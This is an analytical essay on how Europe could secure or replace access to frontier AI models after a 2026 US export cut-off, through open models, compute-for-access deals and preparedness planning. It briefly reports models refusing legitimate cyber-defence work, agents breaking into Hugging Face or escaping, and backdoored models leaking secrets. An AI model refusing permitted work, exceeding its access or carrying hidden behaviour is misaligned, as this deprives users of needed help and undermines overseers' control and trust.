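Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that Chinese models might become subject to export controls. Beijing proposed controls on 23 AI technologies in October, but the draft exempts technology that is already public and simplifies licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Stock also warned that someone could alter a model to leak a company's secrets. His company sells competing models, but this risk is harder to dismiss than export controls because inspecting a model's parameters does not reliably reveal hidden behaviour. Running the model on a machine without internet access would stop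 leaks, but someone could still alter the model to write flaws into a company's software.

If Chinese companies stopped publishing their models, Amazon's Ergo would leave Europe with a fallback about six months behind the frontier. If American companies stopped as well, Europe would depend on Mistral, which could also stop. Governments that pay for Mistral's computing time could make continued publication a condition of the funding.

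### Would "good enough" serve in cyber defence?

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from June, with older closed models. On tasks that test a single hacking skill, it matched closed models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI estimated that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

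In February, UK AISI estimated that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind can complete tasks between about a third and just over half as long as the best model can. The real gap may be larger, because Mythos Preview improved faster than this trend. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

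The lag between closed and open models helps only defenders who have the best closed ones. A European bank with only open models receives each new capability on the same day as criminals, who can remove the model's safeguards. Even with equal tools, the attacker has an advantage, because one flaw is enough to break in, while the bank has to find and fix them all. The bank would be at a greater disadvantage against an intelligence service with a better model.

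An open model is more useful once an attack has begun. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company's engineers first turned to Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but these refused much of the work because it resembled hacking, so the engineers switched to a Z.ai model. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web reports that Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Hugging Face's experience supports Delangue's claim for companies with skilled engineers, but it is little evidence for a hospital with two IT staff.

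Large 4 is probably the most acceptable open model for European public bodies, and ENISA is already working with it, Lautier reports. Stock called it the best open-weight model for cybersecurity. But in Mistral's own comparison, Large 4 scores 51% on an index of finding, reproducing and repairing software flaws, behind DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash at 57% and a Xiaomi model at 56%.

Some defences do not require a better model than the attacker's. Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. Defenders can counter this by shortening the time between publishing a fix and installing it.

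### What could have been ready in 19 days

During the June cut-off, Europeans could have replaced Fable 5 in several ways, which would have taken very different amounts of time.

| Substitute | Time needed | Ready before Fable 5 returned? |
|---|---|---|
| Another closed model, such as GPT-5.5 | Hours or days, since it was already on sale | Yes, but still under American control |
| An existing open model on European machines | Days, with chips and trained staff available | Yes, where users had prepared |
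| An open model with further training | About three weeks, judging by Large 4 | No, but only by a few days |
| A new model trained from scratch | Nearly three months, judging by Large 4 | No |

The open model already existed. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) recorded GLM-5.2 at 51 on Artificial Analysis's index on 17 June, five days after the order, against 60 for Fable 5. GLM-5.2 was level with GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier. Running the model would have been the harder part. Even compressed, Large 4 takes up about 610 gigabytes and needs four data-centre chips, and a national tax office serving millions of people would need many more.

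Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips, then spent three more weeks improving it (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). If a coalition with the same chips and an equally experienced team had started on the night of 12 June, it would have finished around 1 September, two months after Fable 5 came back. Training a new model therefore makes sense only if a cut-off will last for many months, and Ward-Jackson and McBride's triggers do not distinguish long cut-offs from short ones.

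Companies have since made the faster substitutes easier to obtain. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* reported that Mistral began offering GLM-5.3 in August. Mistral also lets customers choose the region where it processes their data, with a guaranteed level of service.

### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on how long the capability lasts. Plutonium keeps for decades and a bomb of an old design still deters, whereas a model loses much of its value within a year, as do the chips and skills behind it. A European laboratory that built one good model in 2026 and then stopped would have little to offer in 2028. The plan calls for repeated adaptation, but that makes latency a programme that needs a permanent budget, and a government short of money could let it lapse without anyone noticing until the next crisis.

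A country without nuclear weapons can function normally while it builds them, but a hospital that loses the AI model behind its patient records has a problem the same morning. Above all, it needs to be able to switch quickly. Regular practice in changing suppliers, the fourth component of the plan, is therefore more urgent than the ability to train models.

Ward-Jackson and McBride also say that AI latency would act as a deterrent. Nuclear latency deters because an enemy fears the weapon that might follow. An AI substitute threatens nobody, and deters only by making a cut-off less useful for putting pressure on Europe. That could influence a government that wants concessions, but the officials behind the June order do not seem to have wanted anything from Europe.

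AI latency is in one respect easier to achieve than nuclear latency, because Europeans can legally download a finished substitute, copy it at almost no cost and test it on real work before they need it.

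## Bargaining for guaranteed access to foreign models

Europe's security teams need the best American models, and a substitute built in Europe would be weaker. Only the companies and governments that control those models can grant access to them, as ENISA found during its five-month wait for Mythos. Under several proposals, Europe would therefore secure a firm promise of access before the next cut-off, in exchange for something valuable.

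The fullest of them is *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, published on 14 September 2026. Monika Schnitzer, who chairs Germany's council of economic experts, convened the group behind it, and Daniel Privitera of the Berlin think tank KIRA Center edited the text. The group's senior members include the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion, the former Commission vice-president Margrethe Vestager and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. No company or government paid for the work. People from industry could comment on drafts but had no vote, and contributors do not necessarily endorse every recommendation.

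### Why the strategy puts access before building

The strategy plans for a world in which AI changes the economy, science and geopolitics faster than any earlier technology, possibly by 2030. A country without the best models would then quickly fall behind, and Europe has no reliable supply of them. *Evropa a špičková AI* (Nič 2026) reports that the strategy calls these assumptions open to dispute. The strategy still argues that Europe must prepare in advance, because data centres take years to build. Some of the preparations, such as faster permits and more technical staff in government, would be useful even if such AI never arrived.

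The strategy covers both building frontier models in Europe and obtaining guaranteed access to foreign ones, but it concentrates on access because building would cost so much. Nič reports the strategy's estimate as roughly €800 billion over the first three years, the same figure that Keynes attributed to what "some imagine". The strategy warns that a half-hearted attempt would probably be the worst choice, because customers pay a hundred times as much for American frontier models as for those of a European "fast follower". A developer that arrives late with a slightly weaker model would earn too little to pay for the next one. In 2024 Martens, an adviser to the strategy, made a similar argument about missing markets.

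### Compute for access

The strategy's central proposal is a trade it calls "compute for access". American and Chinese companies are short of places where they can build data centres and connect them quickly. France, Scandinavia, Spain and Portugal have cheap electricity, and Germany and Poland have old industrial sites whose grid connections can carry gigawatts. A host country would offer the site, the connection and a quick permit. In return, the company would sign a contract guaranteeing access to its models, including restricted programmes such as Glasswing, on the same terms that customers in its home country get.

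The host could enforce the contract because the data centre would be on its territory. Nič explains that a company breaking its promise would lose its favourable electricity supply and, in the extreme case, its chips, which the host would redirect to other users.

Europe would need far more data centres to have enough to trade. The strategy's target is to raise Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity from 5% to 15% by 2030, the same target that Snabe adopted in November. Governments would commit €100 billion and attract €1.5 trillion from private investors, according to Tech.eu's *Europe at "acute risk of marginalisation" unless billions in AI funding committed* (2026). The €100 billion is ten times what the EU and its member states plan to spend on gigafactories. Schnitzer said Europe would need 45 gigawatts of additional power and about €1.3 trillion of investment, and that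 European companies could not manage this alone, according to *Experten-Papier* in the Austrian newspaper Krone. Foreign companies would therefore own much of the capacity, as the trade requires.

The strategy also proposes that willing member states form an alliance to use the points in the AI supply chain that Europe controls as leverage, starting with ASML's machines (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year to act*). The general idea predates this year's shocks. In July 2025, *RAND Europe's Response to the EU Cloud and AI Development Act consultation* (Shamir and Negele, 2025) advised the Commission to make Europe indispensable to others instead of "betting on sovereignty across the stack".

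Nobody has yet shown that hosting data centres secures access to models. The Future Society, a think tank, lists the open questions in *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026). Europe's leverage depends on how scarce computing capacity remains, and may appear only above a certain scale. American companies and officials would need a reason to grant access in return for data centre sites. Europe would also rely on foreign chips, whose supply Washington could restrict.

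The trade assumes that American companies want European sites badly enough to guarantee access to their models in return. *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe*, a post Simon Grimm co-wrote for the blog Silicon Continent, gives reasons to doubt this. Grimm and his co-author interviewed European data-centre companies, all of which said that nobody would build at scale without subsidies. American companies also avoid putting their largest sites in Europe because they fear new copyright rules, fines or special taxes after they have invested.

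A host's right to cut off the electricity is a risk that these companies fear. The more easily a government can enforce the guarantee, the less attractive its site becomes. The contract could reduce this problem by fixing the penalties in advance and letting an independent arbitrator decide whether the company broke its promise. Investors can price a known penalty more easily than a tax that a future parliament might impose.

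### What a guarantee could consist of

A guarantee has to protect Europeans both when a company chooses to serve others first and when its government orders it to stop serving Europe.

A contract mainly protects buyers against a company's own decision to restrict their access. The strategy predicts that developers short of computing capacity will serve domestic customers first. A contract would give European buyers equal priority and the right to sue if they lost it. But Anthropic did not want to withdraw Fable 5 in June, and no contract would have allowed it to ignore the Commerce Department. When American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, a guarantee of equal access would have put Anthropic in breach of a promise it had no power to keep. The contract would still have had some effect, because heavy penalties in Europe would have given Anthropic a strong reason to lobby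 Washington for an exemption.

Data centres on European soil put the building, the electricity and the chips within reach of European courts and officials. But an American company running its model in France is still bound by orders from Washington, and it can delete or lock the model remotely. A government that seized the building might get the chips but not a usable model.

Hosting models in Europe also gives less legal protection than its supporters expect. *Build AI, Don't Block Access* (Barczentewicz, 2026) cites a case in which Canadian authorities obtained an order for data that OVH, a French cloud company, held in Europe. An American order could reach an American company's European site much more easily. Some developers may not bring their best models to Europe at all. The Future Society notes that companies, or the governments that license them, could refuse to keep a frontier model's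 parameters at a site they did not think secure against theft.

Reserved capacity would give the host government the right to use a fixed share of a site's chips. This part of a guarantee could survive an American order blocking a model, because the government could run an open model on the same chips. Reserving 1% of a site with 100,000 chips would provide 1,000 chips. Mistral's Large 4 needs four chips in its compressed form, so the reserve could run 250 copies, each serving many users. The government would need the right to physically control those machines, and its own staff trained to use them. Otherwise the American operator could shut down the reserve too.

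Only an agreement between governments deals directly with an export order. The Brussels think tank CERRE judged in *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (April 2026) that a grand transatlantic agreement on AI was unfeasible for now. It saw more promise in a later "club" of the EU, the United States and other democracies, and recommended modest steps to improve mutual understanding until then. A much narrower agreement could still be useful. Washington could promise to exempt vetted European hospitals, banks and security agencies from an emergency order, or at least to consult their governments before applying it to them.

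A president could break such a promise, but officials would have to set it aside deliberately. In June, by contrast, a single department acted on a Friday evening without consulting the State Department. The Commission's planned blueprint for structured access cannot offer this protection because it binds no developer or foreign government, but it could supply the list of vetted organisations that such an agreement would need.

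### Security institutes as brokers

Grimm's *Getting frontier access*, written in June just before the export order, is mainly about security agencies and armed forces. Grimm writes that America's National Security Agency uses Mythos for cyberattacks, and that American officials also use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems. He found no public evidence that armed forces or security services in Europe were using such models. He thinks national AI security institutes offer one of the shortest routes to the best models.

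An institute that tests models deals directly with the developers and has staff who understand the technology. It could use those relationships to arrange access for the rest of its government. The German government announced on 8 June that it would set up an AI security institute. Grimm wants it to copy UK AISI's higher pay and its freedom to hire foreigners. He also recommends a special law like the one that gave SPRIND, Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, more freedom over hiring and money. He cites the EU's AI Office as a warning because it has rigid pay scales and takes months to hire anyone.

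UK AISI had early access to both Mythos Preview and Fable 5, which supports part of this argument. But that access was for testing, and British users still lost Fable 5 along with everyone else in June. If UK AISI, Europe's best-connected institute, tried to get British defenders onto Washington's list of exemptions, it failed.

For national security work, Grimm therefore proposes a much stronger arrangement, in which American models would run on European soil in air-gapped clusters (computers with no outside connection). He compares this to Britain's Trident missiles, which Britain controls but cannot maintain without American help. The clusters might receive updates a couple of weeks after a new model's release.

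This arrangement would have worked well in June. Washington could not have switched off a disconnected copy overnight, and the copy would have lost little of its value in 19 days, though after a year without updates it would be well behind the frontier. The difficulty is getting the copy. Handing over a model's parameters is clearly an export under American law, so Washington would have to approve the first delivery and probably each update. Trident also rests on a formal agreement between the British and American governments. A technical institute could prepare a similar agreement for AI and check that the cluster was secure, but ministers would have to negotiate it.

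Guaranteed access to the newest models would also change little if government staff could not use them. By Grimm's account, which draws on private conversations, the Commission was still using GPT-4o in late 2025, well after much better models had come out. Its rules barred staff from using closed models on confidential material, so they had to use outdated versions of Meta's Llama.

### Five levers

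The European Commission's Expert Forum advised the EU to assess its leverage across AI and its supply chain, then protect and use it. The forum listed market size, regulatory strength and industrial base among Europe's assets. The table compares the most common levers in these proposals.

| Lever | Who controls it | How fast it works | What it would cost Europe | How the other side could answer |
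|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML's lithography machines | The Dutch government, through export licences | A licence can stop quickly, but chip output would fall much later | Lost sales for ASML and fewer chips for Europe as well | Stop the American supplies that ASML needs |
| Market access | Parliament and the Council make the law; the Commission enforces it | Years for a new law | European users lose the product | Impose tariffs, or stay out of the market |
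| AI Act | The Commission | Weeks for an information request, months for a case | Little for an inquiry, a great deal for a withdrawal | Go to court, or threaten tariffs |
| Data-centre sites and energy | National and local governments, grid operators | Years to build, though a contract could apply from signature | Electricity, land and probably subsidies | Build elsewhere, or withhold chips |
| Anti-Coercion Instrument | The Commission, with a qualified majority of member states | Up to about a year | Dearer imports and probable retaliation | Counter-tariffs, or pressure on states that rely on American troops |

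ASML is the most often cited source of European leverage, because nobody can make the most advanced chips without its machines. But a ban on selling new machines would not stop any model or chip already in use. Factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would keep using the machines they have, and the resulting chip shortage would spread slowly and affect European buyers too. ASML itself also depends on American supplies, according to *Europe's AI Strategy* (Sigl-Glöckner, Görlich and Marx, 2026), an analysis for the Berlin think tank Dezernat Zukunft. The United States has already used this dependence to prevent the sale of ASML's most advanced machines to China in 2019.

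Europe could use ASML to bargain instead of imposing a ban. ECFR suggested in 2025 that Europe keep restricting sales of lithography machines to China in return for an uninterrupted supply of American AI chips. This would do Europe less harm than a confrontation, but the restrictions are already in place, so Washington has little reason to offer anything in return. Europe would have to make Washington believe that sales to China might resume, which would alarm many European governments too. Partners' worries about the spread of more powerful AI may also limit what this kind of leverage can achieve, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The Geopolitics of AGI*.

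Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues would rather strengthen Europe's bargaining power in hardware by investing in ASML and its German suppliers Zeiss and Trumpf instead of in gigafactories. This would build on an industry in which Europe already leads, though it would not help in the next crisis.

Barring Anthropic from the EU market for refusing to guarantee access would be a poor way to secure its models, because Europeans would lose them. The market is more useful as a reason for companies to keep serving Europe. Grimm and his co-author argue that heavy use of American models makes restrictions less likely, because American companies would lose so many customers. They point to Nvidia, which lobbies Washington to be allowed to sell chips to China. But Washington has restricted those sales for years, which shows that such lobbying does not always succeed.

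The AI Act gives the Commission a right to examine models, but the Commission cannot order a developer to sell access to a bank or power company that needs it. Hungary has proposed stationing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, as Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*. Lena argues that even this would leave gaps, because developers would decide what counts as safe and when to stop testing, and would not have to disclose those choices. The teams might still warn European authorities of a dangerous capability before its release, as UK AISI's testers can.

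Trading enforcement for access would be a mistake. If the Commission dropped a case about escaped agents in return for a better deal on Mythos, it would confirm the American complaint that EU rules are a form of trade policy. Every later developer would also expect to be able to get a case dropped by offering better access.

Sites and energy are the most promising bargaining tool, because companies want them and national governments can offer them without threatening anyone. Grimm had argued in April, in *Building liberal compute*, that restrictions might become harder to impose once several American companies hosted infrastructure in European countries. But few large sites agreed in 2027 would be running before the end of the decade, though a government could insist that access begin when the contract is signed. A company could also play one country against another, since France would find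 it hard to demand a guarantee if Spain asked for none.

### The Anti-Coercion Instrument against a 19-day cut-off

The Anti-Coercion Instrument is an EU regulation that took effect in December 2023. It lets the EU respond with tariffs, limits on services and investment, or exclusion from public contracts when a foreign government uses trade to force a change of policy in Europe. The Commission examines the case, the Council decides by qualified majority whether it is coercion, and the Commission then tries to negotiate before it chooses countermeasures.

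Suppose that the Commission had opened an examination on Monday 15 June 2026, the first working day after Fable 5 went offline. The regulation's normal time limits would have produced this calendar:

| Step | Normal limit | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission examines the foreign measure | Four months | 15 October 2026 |
| The Council decides whether it is coercion | Eight weeks | 10 December 2026 |
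| The Commission negotiates and judges whether countermeasures are needed | Six months | 10 June 2027 |

Fable 5 returned on 1 July, which would have been the third week of a four-month examination. The Council could still have been within its deadline in early December, five months later. Determined governments could move faster than these upper limits, but the Council's eight weeks alone are almost three times as long as the whole cut-off.

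The order might not have met the legal test in any case. Under the regulation, a harmful measure counts as coercion only if a foreign country is using it to try to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular policy. Washington demanded nothing from Europe in June.

The instrument is better suited to the dispute over the Google fine. Trump threatened tariffs in response to a decision the EU had taken under its own law, and the regulation covers threats as well as measures already in force. It would also cover a threat to withhold AI models until the EU dropped a case against OpenAI. The instrument cannot restore access to a model quickly enough to help, so its main value to an access strategy is that it might make Washington more cautious about punishing Europe for enforcing the AI Act.

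### Would Washington give up the European market?

Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues think Europeans are worrying about the wrong danger. They accept that Washington can delay access to the most capable models, which matters mainly for cybersecurity and research. But they think a general cut-off is much less likely, because American AI companies could not survive without allied markets.

The think tank supports this with a calculation. The companies earn an average of $46 a month per person today. To give investors the return they expect, they would need about $800 a month from each of 220 million white-collar workers in the United States and allied industrialised countries. If they could sell only to the 70 million in the United States, they would need $2,400 from each, or $3,000 if AI eliminated a fifth of the jobs. The think tank considers such prices implausible, especially while cheaper open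 models are available. In June a million tokens cost $1.60 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 24 cents on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The calculation compares keeping all American allies as customers with keeping none. If Washington cut off only Europe, the companies would still have Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia. If half of the 150 million workers outside the United States are European, losing them would raise the required revenue from $800 to about $1,200 a month per worker. That would hurt the companies, but much less than losing every ally, which would raise it to $2,400. The scarcity that the strategy describes also weakens the argument for the next few years, because a company that cannot build data centres fast enough can sell the capacity that had served Europe to other customers.

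Even so, the argument makes a permanent cut-off of every American model look unlikely, because investors and companies would fight it. It gives little reason to rule out short or selective cut-offs. Losing European customers for nineteen days would barely reduce a company's annual revenue, and in June the companies' commercial interests did not stop the order. A guarantee is therefore most valuable for the cases that Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues concede: sudden emergency orders and new models with strong cyber capabilities.

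### Rules that could keep Europeans out

The EU could also cut itself off from foreign models. Barczentewicz, who teaches law at the University of Surrey, argued this in May for the International Center for Law & Economics, an American research centre that takes money from companies on both sides of the question. The Commission was then drafting the Cloud and AI Development Act. The heads of 25 European cloud companies wanted the act to reserve a share of public contracts for European providers and to exclude any provider subject to foreign laws that reach into Europe. France pushed in the same direction.

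Barczentewicz argues that a strict rule would harm European users, because Europe has too little capacity to replace what the rule excluded. Only three providers with headquarters in the EU reached the top three tiers in a ranking of cloud companies that rent out clusters of AI chips. He expects shortages of advanced chips and memory to last through at least 2027, and the largest buyers have already booked much of the supply. If strict rules also restricted the use of Claude or GPT, European businesses would lose tools that their foreign competitors kept. He accepts that the harm would be smaller for tasks that open models handle well.

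The Commission seems to have avoided most of this. Its 3 June proposal would create a common way of assessing how sovereign a cloud service is, "while keeping most of our market open to like-minded partners", according to the official text quoted in IAPP's *EU AI sovereignty top of mind during AIGG EU's opening keynote session*. In November, Ströbele Romero (2026) made the opposite complaint in *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität*, that the plans for sovereign clouds leave a door open for American corporations. Parliament and the Council could still tighten the rules.

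Strict rules would also weaken Europe's position in a negotiation. American companies that could not sell to European ministries and hospitals would lose less from a cut-off and have less reason to lobby against one. But Barczentewicz wanted Europe to strengthen its place in the Western system of technology controls, and a month later Washington used that system to bar Europeans along with everyone else. Requiring sensitive public services to have a tested alternative would protect them without shutting out foreign providers.

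### Twenty-seven governments or a few

On AI, Grimm and his co-author doubt the EU's usual assumption that it bargains best as a bloc. Eastern European governments need American troops to deter Russia and might yield quickly to pressure from Washington. If they share in every decision, the bloc may be weaker than its strongest members would be alone. Member states also control the things that matter most to AI companies, including permits, energy, taxes and labour law.

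The voting rules strengthen this objection. A qualified majority in the Council needs at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing 65% of the EU's population. Eleven members are formerly communist countries in central and eastern Europe. If all of them refused to support a finding of coercion, they would need only two more governments, however small, to block it. They might not vote together, and some might judge that giving way would invite further pressure. But the US would need to persuade only a few governments. The scenario *Europe 2031* also includes a trade vote that fails.

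Acting alone also creates a problem, because a company can look for the country that demands the least. The strategy's alliance of willing member states would partly solve both problems. Governments with attractive sites could agree on a minimum guarantee to demand, without waiting for the other members, and the Dutch government could coordinate ASML's export licences with them. The alliance could not use tariffs, because the EU controls trade policy, but sites and export licences are more useful for bargaining anyway.

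### A coalition of middle powers

An alliance of this kind could also include countries outside the EU. The investor Judith Dada, in *How Europe must respond to America’s AI warning shot*, wants Europe to start a coalition of countries that each control part of the AI supply chain. She argues that any one part may lose its value as technology changes, but that together they would give the members a stronger position in negotiating access. She also wants more American data centres in Europe, raising Europe's share of world computing capacity to 20% within five years.

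| Proposed member | What it would bring, according to Dada | Why it is hard to use |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's lithography machines | ASML depends on American supplies |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need | Its chipmakers sell to American companies and buy from ASML |
| Japan | A large share of chip-making equipment | It relies on American military protection |
| Canada, France, Norway | Abundant energy | New data centres take years to build |
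| Germany | Industrial data | Private companies own most of it |
| Britain | Skilled researchers and expertise in AI security | Researchers can leave for American companies |

The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could together stop most production of advanced chips. This would give them far more leverage than Europe has alone, but it would also be much more dangerous, because their own industries would stop too. The objection about Eastern Europe applies to this coalition as well, since Japan and South Korea rely on American forces at least as much as Poland does. South Korean chipmakers would be among the first hurt by a Dutch ban on ASML's machines.

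The Tony Blair Institute's *Europe in the Age of AI* proposes a different group, in which the 27 EU members would act with Britain, Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and others. These countries already work together on security, but the group would lack the Asian part of the supply chain.

No group of middle powers appears to have signed an agreement to bargain together for access to models. The one relevant agreement the EU has joined is the US-led Pax Silica. The United States launched it in December 2025 to secure supplies of AI chips and critical minerals, according to Euronews' *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* (2026). Its members coordinate export controls and investment in advanced chips to try to slow China. Britain, Japan, South Korea, India and Australia joined before the EU, as did three EU member states, including Greece and Finland.

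CERRE had cited the EU's absence from Pax Silica as evidence that a grand agreement was out of reach. The EU had joined by 25 June (Brussels Report, *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative*, 2026), during the 19 days when nobody in Europe could use Fable 5. Pax Silica's published aims do not promise members access to American models. Because the alliance coordinates export controls, joining may also make it harder for members to threaten to withhold their own supplies from the United States.

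Membership does give the EU, Japan, South Korea and Britain a regular meeting with the American officials responsible for technology controls. The four could use it to jointly request that any future emergency order exempt a shared list of vetted hospitals, banks and security agencies. This would require little of Washington, and they could draw up the list before the American government agreed to anything. They would need common standards for protecting a model from theft, which Britain's institute could help write.

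## Planning before the next shock: the AGI preparedness report and Europe 2031

A list of vetted hospitals, banks and security agencies would cost little to prepare before the next cut-off. Deciding what else to prepare is harder, because nobody knows how fast AI will advance or what the next shock will be. RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) asked the Commission for one authoritative report on the whole subject. CFG then tested a long list of policies against five possible futures. *Europe 2031* is a story about a single future in which Europe plans badly. Daan Juijn and Michiel Bakker co-wrote both the RAND Europe report and the story.

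### The case for an AGI Preparedness Report

In December 2025 RAND Europe published its study with CFG on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term is contested, and the researchers use it to mean AI systems that match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work. By this definition, AGI could arrive while robots still struggle with physical tasks.

The AGI preparedness report considers it plausible that AGI will arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. This estimate rests on a review of about 300 publications, all in English. The report first collects existing forecasts from expert surveys, forecasting platforms and mathematical models. It then checks whether a shortage of compute, data or better algorithms would make such fast progress implausible, and concludes that near-term AGI is plausible enough for European policymakers to take seriously. The check is useful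 but one-sided, because the absence of an obstacle shows only that AGI could come soon.

In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 struggled to write rhymes or multiply three-digit numbers, and five years later AI models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yet Anthropic's Claude could not reliably run a small vending-machine business. RAND Europe calls this mixture of strengths and weaknesses the "jagged frontier". It advises governments to judge AI by long-term trends instead of single releases. Many people found GPT-5 disappointing in August 2025, but research that the report cites found that it improved on GPT-4 about as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The report's sources end in November 2025, before Mythos, so its list of weaknesses is probably the most dated part of the study.

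At a budget conference in 2025, von der Leyen made a bolder forecast, saying she expected AI to approach human reasoning the following year. RAND Europe quotes the remark as a sign that the subject has reached the top of European politics. In November 2025, 73 scientists asked her to withdraw the remark, saying it relied on technology executives' marketing, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). Their letter does not refute a window that opens in 2030. Still, an official AGI report would face the same suspicion, so it would have to show where its forecasts came from.

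The researchers also audited Europe's preparedness in three respects:

- Awareness: European institutions have little ability to follow progress at the frontier.
- Competitive position: besides its shortage of compute and money, Europe has few of the world's top AI researchers and much higher electricity prices than the United States. European businesses are probably somewhat behind American ones in adopting AI.
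- Strategy: EU plans are increasingly ambitious, but do not match the speed and scale of the competition or fit together well enough to deal with AGI.

Europe's slow response to Mythos four months later supported the finding on awareness, with Britain as the exception.

RAND Europe proposes an "AGI Preparedness Report", commissioned by the president of the European Commission and modelled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. The lead author would need technical credibility, the highest political standing, a small team of experts, and freedom to write an independent analysis. The report would address how Europe can benefit economically from AGI while remaining sovereign, how its institutions and societies can prepare for rapid change, and how it can strengthen international stability. The author would deliver the report within about six months and present it to the EU's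 heads of government at a dedicated event.

Draghi took about a year to write his report. The short deadline is sensible. The Dutch government's scientific council spent three and a half years on a 500-page report about AI that, according to a later study by the Centre for Future Generations, did not mention large language models.

Von der Leyen does not appear to have commissioned the report. The nearest official work is the AI Office's Expert Forum. It was to assess AI's likely trajectories, the EU's strategic position and how the EU could act at the speed of the technology, according to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings*. No leading politician put their name to the forum's findings. The strategy that Schnitzer's group published in September is independent and has famous names behind it, but it has no official mandate. Snabe has a mandate from the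 Commission and works quickly, but his subject is industrial AI.

The author's standing might achieve less than RAND Europe hopes. Even Draghi has secured only a tenth of the public money he wanted for AI infrastructure. A report can give 27 governments a shared account of the problem, which they lacked in April and June, but its author cannot make them pay for the solution.

### Testing policies against five futures

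In *AI Preparedness*, the Centre for Future Generations tries not to rely on a single forecast. It held expert workshops to develop five possible futures, and its staff then drew up more than 40 policies, partly from the RAND Europe study. Evaluators judged each policy's urgency, political feasibility, difficulty and usefulness in every future, stated how confident they were in it, and chose their ten favourites. The centre kept the 20 policies that did well across all five futures, giving extra weight to those with high confidence and many votes.

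It rated six of the 20 as very urgent:

- Create a single EU capital market, so that AI companies can raise money across borders.
- Hire AI experts into government at close to industry pay.
- Set up Special Compute Zones, areas with fast permits for AI data centres and their power supply.
- Use AI to defend critical infrastructure against cyberattacks.
- Fund research on making models, especially open-weight ones, harder to misuse.
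- Invest in the basic science of AI safety.

The Special Compute Zones show how the test works. Companies told the Commission that data-centre permits can take more than 48 months. The centre wants governments to approve sites in advance, preferably at old coal plants, whose grid connections can often carry 500 to 1,000 megawatts. Greece is already turning former lignite mines into data-centre and solar sites.

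| Future | What happens | What the zones would give Europe | Centre's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Progress slows and open models spread | Efficient places to run models | Valuable |
| Big AI | A few companies dominate and restrict open models | Alternatives to foreign cloud companies | Essential |
| Arms Race | The United States and China compete, and export controls tighten | Compute under European control | Critical |
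| Diplomacy | A serious incident or strong evidence of danger brings governments to negotiate | Secure sites for checking that countries keep an agreement | Important |
| Takeoff | AI systems automate AI research | Compute under European control | Critical |

The zones would be useful in every future, but each future would call for a different kind of data centre. In Plateau, an American company's ordinary data centre would do. In Big AI, Europe would need data centres that foreign cloud companies do not own, and in Diplomacy it would need a site secure enough for rival governments to trust. The centre accepts that defence work may require European or public ownership, whereas much commercial work does not. It also presents the zones as low-risk because private demand decides what companies build there. But American companies are the most likely to build there, and their sites would serve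 Europe much less well in an Arms Race than in Plateau. A government would therefore have to reserve land and power for European or public sites now, before knowing which future will arrive.

Most of the six urgent actions are least useful in Plateau but still worth taking, which helps politically. A minister who thinks AI is a bubble and one who expects AGI by 2030 can both vote to hire experts and defend hospitals.

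This approach discards policies that matter enormously in one future and little in the others. The centre says it prefers robust and politically feasible options. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one policy is worth 3 points in each of the five futures, while another is worth 20 in Takeoff and nothing in the other four. If all five futures are equally likely, the specialised policy is worth 4 points on average and the robust one 3, yet only the robust one passes the test. If the chance of Takeoff is only one in ten, the specialised policy is worth 2 points on average and the robust one is the better choice. Choosing between them therefore requires estimating how likely Takeoff is, but the test was designed to work without probabilities.

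One such policy is a plan to shut down European data centres running an AI system that has escaped human control. It would be vital in Takeoff and almost irrelevant in Plateau. Since such a plan costs little to write, governments could keep a short second list, alongside the centre's 20, of cheap preparations that each suit a single future.

The result also depends on the choice of futures. None of the five centres on a financial crash in AI, which would leave some new data centres without customers. In a crash, a government would lose little from having set up a zone with fast permits, but it could lose a great deal if it had guaranteed to buy computing time there. The five also don't include a sudden cut-off by an ally acting for safety reasons, like the June order, although Big AI and Arms Race both involve pressure over access.

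The centre chose the policies by having evaluators score them one at a time, but it warns governments that adopting only some of them would undermine the whole. If that is right, the scores overstate what each policy would achieve on its own. This matters because European governments usually adopt only part of such lists.

### What was already true in Europe 2031

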